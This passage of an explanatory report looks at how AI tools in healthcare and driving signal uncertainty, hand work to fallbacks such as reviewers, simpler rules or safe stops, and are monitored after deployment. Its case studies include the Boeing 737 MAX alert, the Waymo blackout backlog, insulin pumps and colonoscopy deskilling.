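Wrong medicines are much rarer in a real pharmacy, so the chart would cause more needless rejections for each error it prevented. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong medicine and the AI is always right. At the same rates, the chart would prevent about 6 errors and cause about 500 needless rejections. A pharmacy might accept about 80 extra checks to stop one wrong medicine, but it should know that it is making this trade-off.

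A trial with physicians showed a clearer benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained a serious, deliberate error. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numeric rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the rating for each case made the difference. The rating was an average from three models of different families, so it could flag mistakes that ChatGPT itself was confident about.

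Uncertainty displays can save time by leading doctors to check less. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues found in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* that radiation oncologists who saw a map of a model's uncertainty worked faster and were less likely to correct regions with low uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of a model's outlines on spine scans. With uncertainty information, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Checking less is a gain if the low-uncertainty regions are correct, but it lets errors through if the model is confidently wrong. Trust ratings can't be used to tell these cases apart.

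Citations can also signal confidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians were more likely to defer to an answer if they judged that the citation supported it. The study had too few wrong answers to estimate the harm precisely.

### The fall in medical disclaimers

Newer chatbot models give fewer medical disclaimers than older ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

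| Model's release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers.

For 1,500 medical images, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which would still be about half the 2023 rate.

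Sharma and colleagues tested all the models in early 2025 through developer interfaces, so the counts leave out any fixed notice on a chatbot's website. Models released since then may behave differently. The cause of the decline in disclaimers is unknown, but models that were more accurate on the images tended to give fewer, so developers may have thought them less necessary.

The old disclaimers were not well targeted either. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The paper recommends putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it is the more useful part of this advice, because a warning that appears on every answer can't direct users' attention to the serious cases.

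### Why products hide doubt

Users notice when an AI system doesn't express doubt. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Trainee family doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, described language models that sounded certain and whose limits became clear only when challenged.

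Some evidence suggests that users prefer confident products. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although impersonal doubt did not. Fregosi and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high, but also when its confidence was well calibrated. The physicians who assessed spine scans trusted the model more when they could see its uncertainty. A company that hides doubt to please users may therefore be misjudging what some of them want, especially professionals.

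It is reasonable to worry that showing uncertainty will clutter the output. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as either right or wrong. It recommends showing a short summary and making the details available to those who want them, which solves the problem without hiding anything.

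The evidence is strongest for poor calibration, since miscalibrated scores gave almost no benefit in the puzzle experiment. Real models can also be miscalibrated. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described one to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that gave the same confidence score for a patient unlike any in its training data as for a textbook case.

Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for hiding uncertainty, but it is harder to prove. The benchmarks that reward guessing give developers a reason to prefer models that always answer, and a company may fear losing customers to a competitor if its product expresses doubt. None of the experiments or disclaimer counts shows that a company removed a warning for commercial reasons. In aviation, by contrast, official investigators have documented that a manufacturer delayed repairing a warning to suit its product schedule.

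### The silent alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to warn pilots when the readings conflicted. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* states that Boeing decided to wait nearly three years to fix it, as part of the planned 2020 launch of a new version of the plane.

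Boeing kept building aircraft with the faulty alert. In a later letter, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee accused the company of concealing the fault from the Federal Aviation Administration, airlines and pilots for more than a year. Boeing had prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, according to HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (both tolls from Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). In each case, a false reading from one sensor had activated MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. Indonesian investigators cited the missing alert as a factor in the first crash. A working alert would have told the crew that a sensor was suspect, but it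 would not have switched MCAS off, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so nobody can say whether the alert would have saved the plane.

The fault was dangerous partly because pilots couldn't see it. If they believe an alert works, they will take its silence to mean the sensors agree. An AI feature that normally marks doubtful answers creates the same risk if the marking stops working, because every answer then looks safe. The software should therefore show whether the check has run, with a message such as "confidence check unavailable" when it hasn't.

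### Whether to show a poorly calibrated signal

A misleading score can do more harm than no score. In the earlier example, a case was worth a person's time if the model's chance of error was above 7%. If the true chance is 10% but the screen shows 3%, a user who follows that rule will accept an answer they might have checked if they had seen no score.

Users who can't see a confidence score still judge the model's confidence by the length and tone of its answer. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its readers did. Hiding such probabilities because they are inaccurate deprives users of useful information.

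Developers should therefore first check whether the signal ranks cases well. If it does, they can usually recalibrate the percentages. If they have too few labelled cases for that, they can replace the number with a category such as "check this answer", which needs only a sensible cut-off. A signal can rank ordinary cases well but fail on unfamiliar ones, like the patient Lange described. Developers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs and withhold the score or the whole answer when the test flags one.

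If the signal ranks cases badly, recalibration won't help, and the developer should hide the signal. Users then need to know how often the feature is wrong overall and that it can't flag the cases where it is likely to be wrong. The developer may be able to get a better signal from outside the model, as in the physicians' trial, where three other models supplied the ratings. If errors are serious and no usable signal exists, a person has to check every answer, and the feature is worth keeping only if it still saves time after those checks.

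## What takes over when the AI stops

Abstaining or pausing helps only if something else takes over the task. The fallback can be a person, a simpler rule, an earlier version of the model or a safe state, such as a driverless car parked at the side of the road. Any of these can fail for the same reason as the AI, or because more cases arrive than the fallback can handle.

### Four kinds of fallback

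| Fallback | Example | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A radiologist reads the scans the model declines | Time, the relevant information and the skill to work unaided | Too many cases arrive at once, or the person is out of practice |
| A simpler rule | A hospital alerts staff when temperature and heart rate pass fixed limits | Acceptable accuracy on the declined cases, and data that the fault hasn't affected | The rule uses the same faulty data as the model |
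| The earlier version | A chatbot goes back to last month's model | A stored copy that still works with current data and software | The outside world has changed, so both versions are wrong |
| A safe state | A driverless car pulls over | A way to reach that state, and a place where stopping does no harm | Stopping causes harm of its own |

A simpler rule can fail along with the model it replaces if both use the same data. At the hospital whose temperature feed switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a rule that alerts staff above 38 degrees would flag every patient, because a normal temperature now reads 98. Before relying on a rule, a hospital should list the inputs the rule shares with the model and test the rule with each one missing or wrong.

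Whether stopping is safe depends on the task. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a person with type 1 diabetes whose pump delivers no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. A sepsis model that stops sending alerts does no direct harm as long as staff know it has stopped. If they don't know, they may take the silence to mean their patients are well, just as pilots could misread the silence of the alert that didn't work on the 737 MAX.

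### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a model handles 2,000 cases a day and defers 10% of them to two reviewers, who can each check 120 a day. The reviewers can keep up with these 200 cases, but if drift doubles the share of deferred cases, they will receive 400 a day and be able to check only 240.

| | Cases for reviewers per day | Capacity per day | Change in backlog per day |
|---|---|---|---|
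| Normal operation | 200 | 240 | Falls by up to 40 |
| After drift | 400 | 240 | Grows by 160 |
| Feature switched off | 2,000 | 240 | Grows by 1,760 |

After five working days of drift, 800 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than three days for review. If engineers fix the model at that point, the reviewers have spare capacity for only 40 cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 20 working days and the one-week fault delays cases for five weeks in total.

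Two extra reviewers from the first day would have prevented the backlog, since four people can check 480 cases a day. If the extra reviewers arrive only after five days and the drift continues, the backlog shrinks by 80 cases a day and takes ten days to clear. The operator could also let the model answer more of the doubtful cases, but this is sensible only if the wait does more harm than the extra errors. Putting urgent cases first protects the patients who can't wait, but it makes everyone else wait longer.

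Switching the feature off would make the shortage far worse, because checking all 2,000 cases takes 17 reviewers. A team just large enough to handle the model's abstentions could not handle every case. The operator therefore needs a separate plan for a shutdown, such as borrowing staff from other departments, accepting fewer cases or using a simpler rule for the easy ones.

### Why abstentions arrive together

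A capacity of 240 deferrals a day looks ample if each case independently has a 10% chance of deferral. The daily number of deferrals would then average 200, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13. More than 240 would be about three standard deviations above the average, which should happen on fewer than one day in 500.

The calculation fails when one cause affects many cases. A software update to a scanner can make every image unfamiliar to the model at once, and months of few declined cases before the update don't predict how many the model will decline after it.

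Short bursts can also overwhelm reviewers even when the daily total is manageable. Together, the two reviewers can check 30 cases an hour, and 25 normally arrive. If a brief fault adds 100 cases in one hour, 95 are left over. The reviewers can clear only five of these an hour, so they need 19 working hours, or more than two eight-hour days, to catch up. That delay may be tolerable for a medical image, but a car waiting in traffic needs an answer within seconds.

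### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The delays added to the traffic jams.

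Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, so someone had to retrieve it after at most 64. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

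The stopped cars held up other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because cancelling new trips does not move cars that are already stuck.

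Waymo has a telephone line for emergency workers who need a car moved, and the line failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line. Firefighters and other emergency workers moved some cars themselves. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already had trouble with the line one afternoon in June 2025, when they called five times without an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

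Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. That can be enough on a normal day. But if 800 cars in one city each asked for help every ten minutes and each request took a minute, they would keep 80 assistants busy, more than Waymo has on duty for all its cities. These rates are invented. The real ones are not public, and none of the seven companies that answered the senator's questions disclosed how often its assistants step in.

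Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, because the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, under a confirmation procedure from its early deployment. But the design depended on someone answering quickly. A car waiting at a junction for a late reply is not in a safe state, and Waymo could have programmed it to leave the traffic lane if no reply came.

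Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, and its director of product management told ABC7 News that cars there then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This reduces the load on assistants by removing a safety check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage without that check, but better evidence would be how often an assistant had told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

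These changes apply to power cuts, but the next common cause may be different. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An alert that counted every unanswered request, whatever its cause, would cover both kinds of event.

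### Handing a car back to its driver

Some cars drive themselves only on motorways and rely on the person in the driver's seat as the fallback. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. When such a system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a request to take over. At the same moment, the car must switch off any display the driver was using for something other than driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

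The original rules, in force from January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). The version in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres (proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Higher speeds make both fallbacks harder, whether the driver takes over or the car stops itself. The next table assumes that a driver takes eight seconds to respond, or that the car brakes gently to a stop at 3 metres per second squared.

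| Speed | Distance covered in 8 seconds | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 133 m | 46 m |
| 130 km/h | 289 m | 217 m |

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, so the ability to change lanes matters for stopping safely as well as for normal driving.

Experiments in driving simulators usually time the gap between the demand to take over and the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. Drivers who were reading or watching a film tend to take longer than those who were watching the road. After taking the wheel, they may still need time to steer steadily and work out where the other cars are, so a short reaction time doesn't prove that the driver has recovered. Average times are also a poor basis for a time limit, because the slowest drivers are most at risk.

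### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

A hybrid insulin pump uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin, while the user still enters the doses for meals. Medtronic released the first commercial one, the MiniMed 670G, in 2016, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. In automatic mode, it adjusted the supply every five minutes. To stay in that mode, users had to check the sensor with a finger-prick blood test every 12 hours and whenever prompted, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. Outside automatic mode, the pump delivered insulin at preset rates and the user had to make the corrections. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that later pumps have their own conditions for leaving automatic mode.

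*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, with an average age of 12, who started on an early hybrid system. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months, and four more gave up the system later (14% in all). Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six, which left the children on the fallback for an average of about nine hours a day. Use varied widely, so some children probably used automatic mode nearly all the time and others hardly at all.

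Users lost some benefit when they left automatic mode, but leaving was not an emergency. In a trial of the 670G described in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, adolescents' time in the target glucose range rose from 60% before they used automatic mode to 67% with it, about an hour and 40 minutes more a day. Adults' time rose from 69% to 74%. The trial had no control group, so closer attention from the researchers may explain part of the gain. Users who left automatic mode went back to a familiar treatment, and the 670G could still suspend insulin in manual mode when it predicted low glucose.

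In a direct comparison, the newer Medtronic 780G kept glucose in range for longer than the 670G and produced fewer alerts. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that more than 100,000 of its users spent 90% of their time in automatic mode. Those users differed from the Australian children in age and country as well as in their pumps, so the gap between 90% and 63% isn't a fair measure of the improvement, though fewer interruptions probably explain part of it. A manufacturer that tracks only glucose levels in automatic mode would miss the problem, because those readings don't cover the hours when people have switched it off.

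### A simple controller in reserve

Aviation engineers use runtime assurance when they want the benefits of a complex controller that they can't fully verify. They pair the complex controller with a simple one whose behaviour they can prove or test thoroughly. A monitor watches the aircraft and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the aircraft beyond a safety limit.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose an AI flies a drone towards the edge of its permitted area at speed v. The switch takes t seconds, and the simple controller then brakes at a rate of a. The drone needs a distance of

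d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. A monitor that waits until the drone is 40 metres from the edge will let it cross, even if the simple controller works perfectly. At 30 metres per second, the distance rises to about 128 metres, so the monitor has to take speed into account. Ground-collision avoidance on F-16 fighters follows the same principle, except that a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent and then returns control to the pilot.

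Because the monitor checks the aircraft's position and speed, it can catch an AI that is confident and wrong. But it protects only against hazards that engineers have written down. A drone that stays inside its permitted area but photographs the wrong field will never trigger the switch. A very cautious limit makes the simple controller take over when nothing is wrong, and if control returns to the AI too soon, the two can keep alternating.

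The monitor needs trustworthy measurements too, because an automatic intervention can itself be dangerous if its inputs are wrong, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Runtime assurance suits aircraft, cars and insulin pumps, where engineers can define a dangerous state in numbers. It is much harder to apply to a model that reads scans, because no simple rule can detect that the model has missed a bleed.

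### Whether people keep the skill to take over

A person is a weaker fallback if using the AI has eroded their skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The same doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

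The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

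The study was observational, and other changes happened at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also criticises this gap and adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

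The results with the AI on are another reason for caution. Doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it, compared with 28.4% before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. A loss of unaided skill most directly explains a fall on the days without AI, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower the later figures both with and without it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after.

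In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish team describes the study as hypothesis-generating and compares its result to the decline in pilots' manual flying skills under heavy automation.

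Later studies have not found the same loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre over three years, half with AI and half without. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study was not randomised, and ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

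*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
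|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, which is a larger fall than the Norwegian data support, although the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors did better at the end than at the start, but the gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination. By the end they also had well over a year of extra practice, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

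The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is gone. If so, the risk is greatest just after a pause begins, and a hospital that switches off its AI might schedule fewer examinations for the first few weeks. Nobody has tested this directly. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a much larger study of US veterans' hospitals, leaves open whether doctors lose skill.

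A large permanent loss of skill now looks unlikely in colonoscopy, but a smaller or temporary one is possible, and the evidence covers only a single task. Hospitals should therefore not assume that staff will perform as well once the AI is paused as they did before it was introduced. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

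If the AI works, doctors who practise without it on real patients will miss some adenomas they would have found with it. In the veterans' study, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the two changes differed by about five percentage points. A doctor who examined 100 of every 1,000 patients without the AI might therefore find adenomas in about five fewer people. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations with known answers, but they would practise only spotting growths, not handling the camera.

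## What to monitor after release

A fallback can take over only after someone notices that the AI feature has stopped working. Several signals can reveal the failure, but the earliest are weak evidence of whether the model's outputs are correct, and the best evidence can take years to arrive.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Seconds to hours | Missing, impossible or unusual data | Whether the answers are wrong |
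| Output mix and alert volume | Hours to days | A sudden change in what the model predicts | Whether the model or the patients changed |
| Abstention rate | Hours to weeks | More cases unlike the training data | Confident mistakes |
| Overrides and complaints | Hours to weeks | Specific faults that people notice | How common those faults are |
| Audited samples | Days to weeks | An estimate of the error rate | Very rare errors |
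| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years | How often the model was right | How often it is right now |

### Inputs and outputs

Monitoring teams can anticipate some changes in a model's performance before they appear in the data. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, advise teams to subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, because a new treatment policy can change performance on a date known in advance.

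Automatic checks can catch unannounced changes by counting missing values, rejecting impossible ones and comparing each input with its usual range. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that developers use changes in inputs and predictions as proxies for accuracy because the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Like the tests for unfamiliar inputs, these proxies can raise false alarms and miss real changes.

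Some teams also track how much weight the model gives each input. Feng and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because an input's average weight can rise while the input becomes less useful for predicting the outcome.

Technical errors are easy to count, but automatic retries can hide them, so operators should count errors before the retries. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. In tests, 6.6% of its attempts to write a note hit at least one error, but retries fixed most of these and 99.6% of attempts succeeded. If errors tripled and retries worked as well as before, the success rate would still be about 98.9%.

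The mix of outputs is the next signal to arrive. If a model that normally flags 100 patients a day flags 300, or none, someone should look into it the same day. The total can also stay steady while the model gets worse. If it starts missing 20 real cases a day and flags 20 healthy patients instead, it still flags 100.

### The abstention rate

Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the weekly or monthly rate of cases that COMPOSER labels indeterminate. A rise would trigger a change plan, which might include further training on the hospital's own patients. This is sensible because the rate can be calculated without confirmed outcomes and directly measures how often the model receives unfamiliar data. But the study did not test the trigger. COMPOSER performed about as well on patients from late 2019 and early 2020 as on earlier ones, so there was no serious decline to detect.

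Each hospital unit would need its own baseline rejection rate. COMPOSER rejects about 26% of non-septic time windows in intensive care and 15% in emergency departments. If intensive care's share of these windows grew from 20% to 60%, the combined rejection rate would rise from 17% to 22% even if neither unit's rate changed.

It also helps to record why the model abstained. Many abstentions on records with missing data suggest a broken feed, while many on complete but unusual records suggest a new kind of patient. If the abstention rate drops to zero, the check may have stopped running.

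### Overrides and complaints

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of clinician overrides, IT tickets and near misses among its signals. It recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams review them on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and also after incidents and software updates.

An override shows only that a person disagreed with the model, and either could be wrong. Overrides may fall because the model has improved or because staff have stopped checking it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that a hospital can require a clinician to look at an X-ray and still not know how often its reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital has to audit the reviewers as well as the model.

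Complaints are most useful for finding faults that nobody thought to measure. One user reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as her own. Eight of 107 comments concerned confusion about who was speaking, and the developer responded by rewriting the instructions and changing its speech-recognition provider.

User comments are a poor measure of how common faults are. The share of Hyperscribe comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the developer, attribute this to their fixes. That is plausible, but annoyed users may also have stopped commenting. On the developer's test cases, the median score stayed at 83–84% through three rounds of changes to instructions and formats, then rose to about 95% when newer underlying models arrived. The earlier fixes may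 still have reduced errors, because fixing a rare fault hardly moves a median.

Asking more users for feedback may not help much. The US standards agency NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly says that complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own.

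Pooling reports across hospitals makes rare faults easier to see. If a fault harms one patient a year in each of 50 hospitals, each hospital sees one isolated case a year, but a shared register shows 50 similar ones. According to Health Data Management, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI.

### Audited samples

To estimate the error rate, a hospital can have experts check a random sample of cases. The sample has to include patients the model did not flag, or the experts can't find the cases it missed. It also has to be large, because even 100 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 3%.

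Checking only low-confidence or overridden cases finds more errors per hour but overstates the overall error rate, so at least part of the sample should be random. Reviewers should also judge each case before seeing the model's answer, because that answer could sway them. Feng and colleagues cite a project to update a model for delirium (acute confusion). The assessors in that project worked without seeing the model's predictions.

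Guan and colleagues caution that an average can hide a failure in a small group. A hospital that is worried about a particular group should therefore sample more of that group's cases.

### Why accuracy figures describe the past

Confirmed outcomes are the most direct evidence of accuracy, but because of label delay they always describe earlier cases. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will die within 30 days, and the hospital reports its accuracy over the latest 30 days of predictions with complete outcomes. A report on 30 June covers predictions made between 2 and 31 May, so it will look normal even if a software update breaks the model on 1 June. The first report to cover only predictions from the broken model will come on 30 July, 59 days after the update.

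Daily reports would show the fault sooner, but only gradually. If labels arrive after d days and each report averages over w days, the predictions in a report are about d + w/2 days old on average, or 45 days in this example. A shorter averaging period makes the figure more current but noisier.

Using only the outcomes that have already arrived would give a biased figure. A hospital learns of a death at once but has to wait 30 days to confirm that a patient survived that long, so the early results contain too high a proportion of deaths. In cancer screening, women the model flags may have a biopsy within weeks, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. A rise in false alarms is therefore visible long before a rise in missed cancers.

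Checking predictions against an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well a model for 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. They argue that this substitute doesn't have to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm about the model does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. But the model might get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well, and this check would miss that.

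### When treatment makes a good model look bad

A medical alert is meant to help prevent the event it predicts. When it does, the alert looks false in the record. Feng and colleagues note that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, which prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the model's positive predictive value appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model is unchanged and the fall comes from successful treatment. If the model also misses 10 patients who deteriorate, its apparent sensitivity falls too, from 80% to about 67%.

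| Share of deteriorations that treatment prevents | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Nine tenths | 4 | 4% | 29% |

The distortion can also make worse care look like an improvement on the monitoring chart. If tired nurses stop responding to alerts, positive predictive value climbs back to 40% while patients get worse care. Retraining on records from when nurses were responding is also risky, because a new model could learn that patients like those the old one flagged have a 20% risk instead of 40%, and stop flagging them.

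Alerts can also appear more accurate than they are. If a hospital counts patients as septic only when a doctor orders certain tests and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders makes it more likely that the patient will be counted as septic and the alert as correct.

### Three remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the alerts for some patients, chosen at random. The model still scores these patients, but staff don't see the result, so the outcomes can be used to check the predictions without the alert's influence. The ethical objection is that some patients would miss treatment that could help them. Estimating a predictive value of 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 withheld alerts. In the example, about 37 of those patients would deteriorate, including 18 who would have been spared by treatment prompted by the alert. Withholding alerts is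 easier to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether they help. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality programmes usually consider only minor variations on standard care.

Hospitals can instead use a surrogate outcome that treatment hasn't had time to change, such as a blood test taken soon after the alert. This deprives nobody of treatment, but an abnormal result is not the same as deterioration. Staff may also test flagged patients more often, missing abnormal results in patients who weren't flagged.

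The third option is to model the treatment's effect and estimate what would have happened without it. Analysts then have to know why some patients got treatment and others didn't. Suppose the AI model flags 100 patients. Doctors treat the 50 who look sickest, 30 of whom would otherwise deteriorate, and leave the other 50 untreated, 10 of whom deteriorate. If the records don't capture how sick patients looked, the analyst may assume that the untreated patients' 20% risk applies to everyone and conclude that the AI model's predictive value is 20%, when it is really 40%. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the analyst has no untreated group for comparison. Feng and colleagues add that in continuous monitoring, such assumptions have to hold at every point in time. They concluded in 2022 that no definitive solution existed.

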